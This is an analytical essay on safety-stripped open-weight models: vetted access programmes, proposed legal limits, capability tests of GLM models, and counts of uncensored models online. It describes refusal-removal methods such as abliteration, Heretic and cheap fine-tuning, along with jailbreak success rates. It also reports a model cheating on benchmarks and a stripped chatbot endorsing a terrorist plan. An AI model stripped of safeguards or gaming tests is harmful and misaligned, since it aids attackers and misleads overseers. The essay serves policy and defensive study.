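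O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, welcomes a head start for selected defenders but doubts that it reaches the right people. Large companies depend on free software whose maintainers often have no security budget. If only the companies get the model, those maintainers will face automated flaw-finding without having the same tool. This is a fair criticism of a programme that favours big customers, but it doesn't support open release, which would also give the tool to the maintainers' attackers.

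### Keeping stripped models in house

Some supporters of vetting would go further and keep fully stripped models, which refuse nothing, inside the company that develops them. Approved outsiders could use only a permissive variant that still refuses some requests. A tester working for a hospital, for example, needs help attacking one server, but a fully stripped model would also tell her how to make a nerve agent, which her job doesn't require.

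*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 OpenAI study, shows how a developer can learn from such a model without sharing it. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues wanted to know the worst that somebody could do with it. They removed its refusals and trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking exercises. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its High risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't greatly advance what such models could do. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss, but the company did not publish the altered versions.

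The finding is out of date, because a model's falling short of o3 in 2025 is little evidence of how dangerous a model released at the end of 2026 would be, when OpenAI rates its own leading models Critical for cybersecurity. The procedure is still useful. A developer about to publish weights can build the most dangerous version it can manage, compare it with what is already available, and then decide whether to release them. Outsiders will strip out the model's refusals anyway, so testing only the version that refuses would miss the main risk.

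If nobody outside the company can use the altered model, the public has to take the company's word for the test results. OpenAI has partly addressed this by giving outside experts supervised access to helpful-only models. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company asked specialists to try such a model on biological scenarios of their own and judge how much it would help a novice or an expert. The specialists need a model without refusals, because a refusal would not show whether the model could have answered, but they can do this work without a copy of the weights.

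The in-house rule works less well for people who test AI models for a living. Trusted Access for Cyber covers attacks on computer systems, so the bank that needs hostile prompts to test its chatbot doesn't fit neatly into Blue or Red. Unless a developer offers a permissive variant for that work, the bank's red team has a better reason than the hospital's red team to want its own stripped model.

### Small and foreign teams

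In April OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" for access and wrote that it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The rules it later published still leave the company a good deal of discretion. Its reviewers consider, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which Cisco can show more easily than a student can. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

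The restriction on individuals is a bigger obstacle. Apart from occasional exceptions, they can't get Daybreak Red, so an independent tester with a genuine client usually can't apply for the permissive variants under their own name. Blue access also lags behind OpenAI's new models. For example, it reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol or either version of Astra. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers.

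OpenAI has responded mainly with money and free services. By April it had offered free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects. In June it helped fund Patch the Planet, an initiative to help maintainers deal with flaws that AI tools find. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. These measures meet part of O'Shei's complaint. A maintainer may get a strong model's results, and sometimes the money to act on them, without getting the model. This arrangement helps with known code in a known project but does little for an independent red teamer, who has to attack whatever the client runs.

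Teams outside the United States depend on an American company's decision to grant access and on the American government's tolerance of that decision. Axios reported that by June OpenAI had partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and institutions of the European Union. In September OpenAI offered access to the government of Ukraine, whose hospitals and power grid face persistent Russian attacks. These arrangements are with governments, mostly of countries friendly to the United States, and don't help a small security firm elsewhere prove that it is honest. A firm that is denied access can still download a Chinese open-weight model and strip its safeguards, which is presumably not the outcome the vetting is meant to produce.

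### Who chooses the testers

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) objected to letting companies choose who may test their models. They pointed out that testing a model's safety often requires doing what its terms of service forbid, such as getting it to produce harmful text. Some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action, even if they acted in good faith. The paper argued that companies' own access programmes were inadequate because they admitted too narrow a range of people, lacked funding and were not independent of the company's interests.

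Researchers have asked AI developers to make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed accepted rules for disclosing their findings, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. To keep impostors out, a company could let an independent body, such as a university, decide which researchers qualify, or set up a transparent appeals process.

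The objection is weaker when the target is a client's server. OpenAI has little to lose if the hospital's tester finds a flaw in an appointments system. It has a great deal to lose if a researcher shows that GPT-6 Cyber can easily be prompted to ignore its remaining limits, and it would be choosing who does that research. OpenAI announced that spring that it had given GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to evaluate the model's abilities and safeguards. Both are government bodies and can reach conclusions that the company dislikes, but they had the model because the company agreed to provide it. It may not agree to provide a model to an academic with an awkward question.

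A safe harbour would protect people who test a model they can already reach, but it would not force a company to give anyone a permissive variant. A supporter of vetted access could therefore accept the whole proposal and still want GPT-6 Cyber kept behind an application form. Letting the independent body also decide who gets the permissive variants would be a more demanding change. The body would still have to check identities and purposes, and it would need the host's records to find out whether it had been deceived.

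## The case for legal limits on distribution and sale

Vetted access works only where a host chooses to vet. OpenAI can turn applicants away from Daybreak Red, but Abliteration.ai had no robust identity check when it launched its stripped GLM-5.3, and someone who downloads a stripped model to run at home has no host to vet them. Supporters of legal limits want the law to require some of OpenAI's precautions and to restrict forms of distribution that make them impossible.

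### Why a publisher can't police a download

Someone who has published a model's weights can't cut off a criminal's access to the model, as a host can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that nobody can roll back all the copies of a public model.

Developers of published models also cannot monitor use, detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident back to its source, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The admission carries some weight because Z.ai, which made GLM-5.3, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise.

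If a stripped model's download page is labelled "for authorised red teaming only", a hospital's tester and a thief can both download the model without showing a contract. Even if the label is part of a licence, the publisher would have to find out who broke it before enforcing it. Tse and colleagues also cite research showing that use restrictions don't reliably survive when people modify a model and upload the result.

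Their framework also explains why distribution matters when only some people can strip a model. It separates ordinary users, who don't alter weights, from skilled developers, professional teams and organisations with nearly the resources of the model's developer. Once a professional team strips a large model and publishes it, users with far less skill can get it. Limits on distribution are meant to keep stripped models from reaching those users.

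### Stripped models in Congress

On 22 April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives tried safety-stripped models in a closed-door session run by researchers from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a federally supported consortium. Politico's report, which the House Homeland Security Committee republished as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), describes a comparison from NCITE's research. Users asked a model with its refusals intact and an abliterated one to plan an attack on the America 250 celebration in Washington. The intact model refused, while the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

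NCITE (2026) quotes Andy Ogles, who chairs the committee's cyber subcommittee, as saying that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access". In a video he also spoke of a kind of black market, but NPR pointed out that people get these models and the tools to make them from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets. This helps the case for regulation, since a legislature can impose duties on a known company much more easily than on an anonymous seller.

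The researchers returned on 1 September with seven laptop stations. NCITE (2026) reports that a congressional staffer obtained a plan for a terrorist attack and asked the chatbot whether to go ahead, and that it replied, "Yes, you should."

These sessions were good evidence that the models would answer, but much weaker evidence that the answers were dangerous, because a quick and confident answer may contain nothing that a kidnapper couldn't have worked out alone. The organisers also concealed the models' names in April, which makes the exercise hard for outsiders to repeat.

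On the day of the second demonstration, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, criticised Abliteration.ai's new service. Wright quotes him as alarmed that American companies were "commercializing access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation", and that American technology was helping to develop and run such models. He was criticising a business that sells access, which is a narrower target than everyone who owns a stripped model. The federal government's new review of advanced models did not address his complaint, because it was voluntary and, according to POLITICO Pro's *Washington’s Fight Over Advanced AI*, exempted open-weight systems.

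### Tests before release, duties after it

Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, set out a more detailed programme in July 2026. His organisation had just tested how readily 27 models would help terrorists, and the two safety-stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Hadley doesn't oppose open weights, which he values for privacy and national independence, among other things. He objects that governments can have a closed model withdrawn, as happened with Fable 5, but can't do the same with one whose weights have been published.

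He would therefore expect any developer about to publish a frontier model to try removing its refusals and publish the results. If the attempt succeeded and the model was highly capable, the developer might have to restrict or cancel the release.

The result of a legal test would depend heavily on which stripping methods it used. Voss (2026), in *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks*, reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University altered models to make abliteration harder. On Llama 3, the success rate of a standard method fell from 85% to 1.8%. The success rate of Heretic, the automated program, fell only from 88.7% to 18%. A developer who tried only the standard method could advertise a model as nearly impossible to strip. A legal test would therefore have to name several methods, including further training, and somebody would have to keep the list up to date.

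At present, most models would probably fail a thorough removal test. Tse and colleagues write that off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of changes that a downloader can make. If nearly every model fails, regulators can't use the result to decide which releases to worry about, and have to rely on the other half of Hadley's condition, how capable the model is. OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss roughly measured that capability by stripping the model and then testing what it could do. Hadley wrote that he knew of no major open-weight release with a published removal test. The OpenAI study comes close, although it was not designed to measure how hard the refusals were to remove.

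Hadley's other main proposal is to extend duties to everyone in the supply chain between a published model and its users, including model libraries, cloud companies and inference providers (companies that run models for others). He thinks inference providers in particular could investigate customers who run stripped models at scale. He warned that somebody might offer a stripped frontier model as a hosted service from a permissive country. By the end of August, Abliteration.ai was selling a similar service from Palo Alto.

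The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stops short of recommending a ban. It does say that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, including what happens when people retrain the model to remove its protections. It describes several other measures, each with a cost:

- Developers can filter harmful material out of the training data. This can resist malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, but it may remove useful abilities too. The hospital's tester would lose a good deal if a developer filtered out everything about exploits.
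- They can give auditors full access before release, or release the model to progressively larger groups. Both may reveal problems while the developer can still act on them, though they delay everyone else.
- Platforms can remove models that people have modified for harmful purposes. Removal is a significant barrier to many casual users but not to motivated ones, and legitimate and malicious uses are hard to tell apart.
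- Governments can judge a release by its marginal risk, though small increases can add up over successive releases.

The review also finds it unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harm. A law would have to choose.

### Six possible targets

"Banning stripped models" could mean at least six different rules. They bind different people, and each would need its own exemption for authorised testing.

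| What the rule restricts | Whom it binds | What an exemption must allow | What a red team loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a stripped model | Anyone who removes refusals, including researchers | Stripping for one's own tests, even before a client has signed | The ability to adapt a new model as soon as it appears |
| Possessing one | Everyone with a copy, from hobbyists to police | Copies kept between jobs or shared with subcontractors | A private offline model, unless the team can prove its status |
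| Publishing one | Uploaders, and possibly libraries such as Hugging Face | Transfers to named people whose purpose the sender has checked | Ready-made public copies |
| Selling one | Anyone who charges for a copy or for access | Sales to customers who prove their identity and authorisation | Quick, anonymous purchase |
| Hosting one | Anyone who runs it for others, paid or free | A firm's servers for its own staff, and hosts that vet outsiders | Some confidentiality, if hosts must keep records |
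| Releasing a stock model that is easy to strip | The original developer | Controlled downloads for approved testers | The stock model itself, unless approved, and so the chance to strip it |

"Authorised" is hard to define. A law could require written permission from the owner of the system under test. That would cover the hospital's tester, whose contract names a server and a set of dates, and the bank, which can authorise attacks on its own chatbot. It would not cover a security firm that prepares its tools before it has a client, or an academic who studies how refusals work without attacking anyone's system.

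A rule against making or possessing these models would therefore need a broad exemption, which a thief could also claim. Nobody would examine the claim until the police found the model. The exemption can be narrower under a rule on sale or hosting, because the seller or host can ask for the contract before providing anything. Forged contracts would still be a problem, as they are for OpenAI.

### If people can strip models themselves

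The substitution argument is strongest against rules on making and possessing stripped models, and it is enough to reject both. According to Akerman, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann told the *Financial Times* that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A possession offence might give prosecutors an extra charge after they seized a computer for another reason, but it would rarely prevent the crime, and the burden would fall mainly on law-abiding testers.

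There is still some case for banning the publication of stripped weights, because some people who would download a finished model would never make one. But the ban would not cover Heretic, which is software for stripping models and contains no stripped model itself. Extending the ban to such software would also cover research tools. Selling a stripped model as a downloadable file differs little from publishing it, since a buyer with modest skill could make the same file for free.

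Legal limits on hosting stripped models and selling hosted access are much harder to get around by stripping a model oneself. A criminal who strips a small model on a laptop still can't run GLM-5.3 on it, so the small model is a poor substitute for Abliteration.ai's service. A host is also easier to find than a copy on a laptop, and it can check each customer before granting access.

A capable group could get around a hosting rule by renting general-purpose servers and loading its own stripped model onto them. Hadley's duties for cloud companies are meant to prevent this, but a company that inspects what its customers run may also learn about the hospital's unpatched server. Limiting the duty to large-scale use would reduce that problem but not remove it. Customers could also use a host abroad, perhaps through a switching service like AllModels.

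A hosting rule would also do little about the scenario that alarmed Congress, because people can run such models at home for free, as NCITE stressed. If a small model is enough to encourage a lonely person towards violence, restricting Abliteration.ai won't help. The rule would help most where model size matters, as it probably does in finding and exploiting new software flaws.

Legal limits could also cover the release of the stock model. The objection that anyone can strip a published model supports such limits, because if it is true, control is effective only before publication. Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones. A developer would publish the weights in full only if the risk remained broadly acceptable even for stripped versions. Models with tolerable risks would get staged, gated or hosted release, and the developer would suspend the release of any model that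 crossed a red line. CFG's *Beyond the binary* likewise favours degrees of openness that depend on demonstrated safety over a simple choice between open and closed models.

This rule would take the most away from defenders. Hugging Face used an unmodified open-weight model to investigate the attack on its systems, and a rule strict enough to keep comparable models from criminals might have kept it from Hugging Face too. The rule would also favour companies that sell closed models. Wright (2026), in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*, argues that fears about open weights are at least as much about winning the AI race as about safety. The fears may still be justified, but Wright's argument is a reason to have someone other than a competitor set the threshold.

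One country also can't enforce such a rule alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls managing open-weight risks an area of mutual interest, partly because the models spread across borders. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that US senators were negotiating a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models. That power could stop an American developer from publishing its weights. It could perhaps keep a Chinese model off American platforms, but it couldn't stop Z.ai from publishing the next GLM in China.

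## How much a stripped model can do in tests

Any rule about stripped models burdens honest testers, so it matters how much harm the models could do. Researchers have tested this by asking models dangerous questions and grading the answers, and by giving them flawed software or a simulated network to attack. Most of the recent attack tests used stock models, so their results are indirect evidence about stripped ones.

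### What stripping adds

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tries to measure the difference that stripping makes. It compares five of Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without their refusals. The toolkit strips models by further training and by abliteration.

They took two measurements of each model. Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that it gets right, and compliance is the share of dangerous biology requests that it answers. Multiplying the two gives what the researchers call effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is how much that score rises when the refusals come out:

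safety gap = (accuracy × compliance after stripping) − (accuracy × compliance before stripping)

Suppose a small model gets 40% of the questions right and a large one 80%. Each complies with 10% of dangerous requests as released and 95% after stripping. If a model's score is its accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate, stripping raises the small model's score by 34 points, from 4% to 38%, and the large model's by 68 points, from 8% to 76%.

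Those figures are invented, but the real models followed the same pattern. Compliance rose sharply after stripping, and the gap widened with model size. The formula accounts for part of the widening, because once a model answers nearly everything, its score depends almost entirely on its accuracy, and larger models are more accurate. The more informative finding is that the larger models were as accurate after stripping as before, or slightly more so.

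The score is less meaningful for the smallest models. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew no biology but answered every question would still score about 25%. A quiz also can't show whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

A quiz would also miss some kinds of damage from stripping. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism warns that abliterating the largest models is uncertain and can make them perform worse. Even slight damage could matter in a long task. Suppose a model attempts a 32-step attack in which any mistake ends the attempt. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it will finish about 52% of its attempts. If stripping lowers that rate to 96%, a drop that would hardly show on a quiz, it will finish only about 27%.

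### Questions a terrorist might ask

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, published in July 2026, covered a wider range of models. Hadley's team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse the team had identified. Each prompt was a single question, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal. The team worded each request three ways, with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and with a claim to be doing research.

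The team judged each answer's usefulness by comparing it with what a competent person could have found online in a similar time. By that standard, about a third of the responses gave real help towards making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. This is a better test than counting refusals because it comes close to measuring marginal risk. However, the result depends on the quality of the comparison search, since a poor search would make every model look more dangerous.

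The models refused 57% of the prompts outright and answered another 15% after warning that the request was dangerous. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security (avoiding detection) and about planning or running operations with AI agents.

Anyone could download the two stripped models from mainstream model libraries. Their compliance rates of 89% and 100% were much higher than those of the stock models. Across the sample, models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the same requests presented as research, so stripping helps a terrorist who lies about his purpose less than one who states it. Both averages seem to include the two stripped models, so the figures for stock models alone would be somewhat lower.

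Some of that compliance may have been worthless, since Hadley says a confident but nonsensical answer is useless to a terrorist. Nine of the 27 models produced accurate, usable instructions on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons at least once. At least seven of those nine were stock models, since only two of the 27 were stripped.

### When the stock model rarely refuses

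Stripping adds even less to a stock model that hardly ever refuses. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, came close to being such a model in cybersecurity. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its tests of the model in July 2026 as *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*.

The centre first made 30 requests to GLM-5.2 for help with cyberattacks, all clearly malicious or unauthorised. The model refused most of the requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

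The testers then gave the model 10 tasks that involved building an exploit but didn't mention crime. It could take up to 300 turns on each, and it never refused. A thief who wanted an exploit for the hospital's appointments server could probably use the original GLM-5.2 instead of a stripped copy, as long as he didn't mention the crime.

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, set in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). The government's first test produced a different result, probably mostly because its 30 requests had an openly bad purpose. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested.

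GLM-5.2 did not refuse, but it was not the most capable model. ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model gets a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. With credit for partial progress, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release. The testers had turned off the closed models' usual filters, so the public would have got less out of those models.

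CAISI did not test a stripped GLM-5.2. It called its safeguard results a lower bound on misuse because people can also remove the model's refusals. But the model rarely refused to write exploits even with its safeguards in place. A ban on stripped copies of such a model would therefore do little to keep exploits from criminals, and whatever danger the model poses comes mainly from the developer's decision to publish it.

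### GLM-5.3 and working exploits

GLM-5.3 followed in August and was considerably better at attacking software. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared it with Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports the two models' scores on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

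The 12% isn't comparable with GLM-5.2's 21.4% in the government test, which gave credit for partial progress. Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

An attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one working exploit about 72% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. The model probably succeeds repeatedly on a few flaws and fails every time on many more.

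Anthropic also set 100 tasks in open-source software that each required the model to take full control of the order in which a program runs its instructions. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero, and Anthropic takes this change as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold. Four successes are weak evidence for that, although even one could be enough for a criminal.

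In a less formal but more worrying trial, one of Anthropic's researchers set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser, and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Unlike models tested on ExploitBench, it had no patch to work from. This was one session, and a company is more likely to publish a session that worked, but it shows that the model can sometimes both find the flaws and build the attack.

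GLM-5.3's refusals did little to prevent such use. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but that defenders can benefit too. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

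The reporters Baptista and Chen describe several layers of protection at Z.ai, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's restrictions at about $1,200. That is much more than it costs to strip a small model on a laptop, but very little for a criminal gang or a security firm.

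If simple tricks already work most of the time, Abliteration.ai's stripped GLM-5.3 mainly saves its customers the trouble of using them. That can still matter in an automated attack, where a refusal may stop the whole run until a person steps in. But it adds less than Z.ai did by publishing the weights.

GLM-5.3 can also exploit flaws that developers have only just fixed. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the "patch gap" in the Firefox browser, the time between its developer, Mozilla, publishing a fix in the source code and users receiving the update. Anyone who reads the fix during that time can work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3 turned the published fixes for six recent releases into working exploits, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Loading a web page in the unpatched browser was enough to let an attacker read the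 user's files or steal saved passwords.

This was a controlled experiment, but its starting point was realistic because Mozilla's fixes are public before its users have them. It also required neither a secret flaw nor the best closed model.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

After a closed model gains an ability, defenders have roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up before that ability is available without refusals. Stripping out the refusals adds little delay, as Abliteration.ai's quick launch showed.

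The UK's AI Security Institute estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded novice could manage to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

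The institute also ran models on simulated company networks. One, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for cyberattacks even when it came out. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore lagged the leading models by more than seven months on this test, longer than the institute's headline range of four to seven months.

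In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a different measure, a cyber version of the capabilities index kept by the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on this cyber index in October.

| Estimate | Open-weight models | Type of test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Models released from January to September 2025 | Internal cyber evaluations | 6 to 10 months |
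| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capabilities index | 6 to 7 months |

Because the measures differ, the table doesn't show that the gap widened again between June and October. Anthropic's results suggest a shorter lag in writing browser exploits. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview and wrote them almost as often. A model can catch up on writing exploits and still be behind on long attacks. In July the British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

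Price narrows the practical gap further. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the Claude Opus models in the comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford only a few failed runs with the best model may be able to afford dozens with a cheap one.

People at home have to wait longer than these estimates suggest, because they can't run a model the size of GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models from a year or less earlier. A hobbyist with a stripped model may therefore be up to a year behind, while a criminal who rents servers or uses a service like Abliteration.ai's is perhaps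 half that far behind.

Defenders can do a lot with that head start. Anthropic reports that the defenders it gave access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But slow updating uses up some of that time, and the Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix can help an attacker.

If a lag of six to seven months held, an open-weight model as capable as November's GPT-6 Cyber would appear around May or June 2027. This is only a rough guide, because AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 has since repeated at least part of one of those jumps.

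### Test networks and real ones

The institute's simulated networks have no defenders. Experts arranged flaws in them to form a path from the entrance to the target, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Staff at a well-defended company might notice the intruder after a few steps and disconnect the compromised machine. The simulation may be closer to real conditions at a small hospital with no security team.

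Open-weight models have also been weakest at long attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that the model's technique on limited tasks was comparable to closed models', but that it solved none of the challenges in a set of long attack scenarios. It had trouble continuing when each step depended on the one before. Irregular later tested GLM-5.3, which completed some multistage attacks, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

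The cheating makes the scores harder to interpret. A thief doesn't care whether a model breaks the rules, as long as it gets in. But if the model uses a shortcut that exists only in the test, such as an answer left where it can find it, the score overstates what it could do in a real network. An authorised red team also has to worry that a model that violates instructions may act outside the scope of the team's contract.

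Exploit tests can also understate the danger. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI adds more risk across the whole course of an attack than by developing exploits. An attacker also has to choose a victim, perhaps fool an employee, move between machines and sort through stolen data. A model that never completes a browser exploit could still speed up much of that work, yet it would score zero on a test that measures only completed exploits.

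The terrorism tests have a similar limitation. Graders can tell whether an answer is accurate and hard to find elsewhere, but not whether a reader would have the skill, materials and nerve to act on it. Hadley thinks the greater danger may be encouragement over a long conversation. His pilot did not test this because each exchange was a single question and answer.

None of these tests measures how many people would attempt an attack. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month by 6 October, when the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). That is a short time, and investigators may struggle to identify a model that an attacker ran on their own machines.

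## What is known about misuse of published stripped models

Researchers have counted thousands of stripped models available for download, but they know much less about what people do with them. Few detailed accounts of attacks exist, and in most of them the attacker used an ordinary hosted model. The clearest exception is the case of a man in Taiwan who ran his attacks almost entirely on stripped models because other models had refused his requests.

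### Counting models without running them

Lin and colleagues wanted to find the uncensored models on Hugging Face, which hosted more than 700,000 language models by June 2024. Installing one takes at least ten minutes, so just installing them all on a single machine would have taken about 13 years. The team instead inferred each model's likely behavior from how it was made.

By July 2025 the team had collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and "lewd". They drew a graph linking each model to the models and datasets that went into it. A model without refusals probably still has none after further training on harmful text, even if its page doesn't mention refusals. The team started with labels for 2,436 models and 171 datasets whose published descriptions made their status clear, and trained a neural network to extend those labels along the links. The network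 classed 11,598 of the models as uncensored.

It agreed with the known labels about 99% of the time. But those labels came from descriptions, so the team also tested how some of the models behaved. They picked 12 models made by each of four methods and added the models these were built from, for a total of 84 uncensored models and 22 censored ones. They sent each model 55 harmful requests.

Lin and colleagues report that all 84 models were uncensored, but on average these models answered only 69% of the requests, compared with 23% for the censored group. They answered 89% of the requests about malware but 40% of those for adult content. In this study, therefore, "uncensored" models refuse much less than usual but may still refuse quite often.

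About three-quarters of the models in the total (8,647) are compressed copies of others. If one person strips a model and another uploads it in five compressed sizes, the count goes up by six. Only 548 of the models came directly from abliteration.

The study's download figures are an even poorer measure of stripped models. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million altogether. Seven of the ten most downloaded, including the top one, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, are unstripped models released by the French company Mistral and the research group EleutherAI. Those seven account for about 73 million downloads, or two-fifths of the total.

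### Three counts with three definitions

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) used a simpler method, searching Hugging Face for 18 keywords, and found 8,608 uploads. Some of the keywords, such as "abliterat" and "decensor", clearly refer to removing refusals, but others, such as "unlock" and "roleplay", also match models that may have kept all their refusals.

The security company ThreatDown used a much shorter list of search terms in *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026), counting only models whose names contain "abliterated", "uncensored", "heretic", "decensored" or "unfiltered". The search returned 15,865 uploads, which came to 6,644 distinct models after ThreatDown merged duplicates, including copies in different file formats.

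| Count | Date | What qualified a model | Number | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Its origins, as a neural network judged them | 11,598 models, including compressed copies | About 179 million in total |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | A match with any of 18 keywords | 8,608 uploads | 43.1 million in total |
| ThreatDown | July 2026 | One of five terms in its name | 6,644 models, from 15,865 uploads | More than 22 million in 30 days |

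The supply of stripped models has almost certainly grown, although the table seems to show a decline when read from top to bottom. ThreatDown found nearly twice as many uploads with five search terms in July 2026 as Sokhansanj had found with 18 ten months earlier. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* reports that people published 75 new guardrail-free models in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026, the busiest month. The program Heretic probably explains part of the increase, since it became more popular from February. NPR reports that, by May, abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumbered those stripped in other ways.

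The three totals measure different things, so none of them is the "right" one. A count of models that will comply with harmful requests has to include base models, as Lin and colleagues' does. ThreatDown's figure is closer to the number of deliberately stripped models, though it relies on publishers' labels and misses any stripped model with an innocent name.

Models labeled as stripped usually do comply with more unsafe requests. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five stock models on 50 unsafe prompts. On average, the modified models complied with 80% of the prompts and the stock models with 19%, though one stock model, a small DeepSeek model, complied with 39%.

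### Downloads and users

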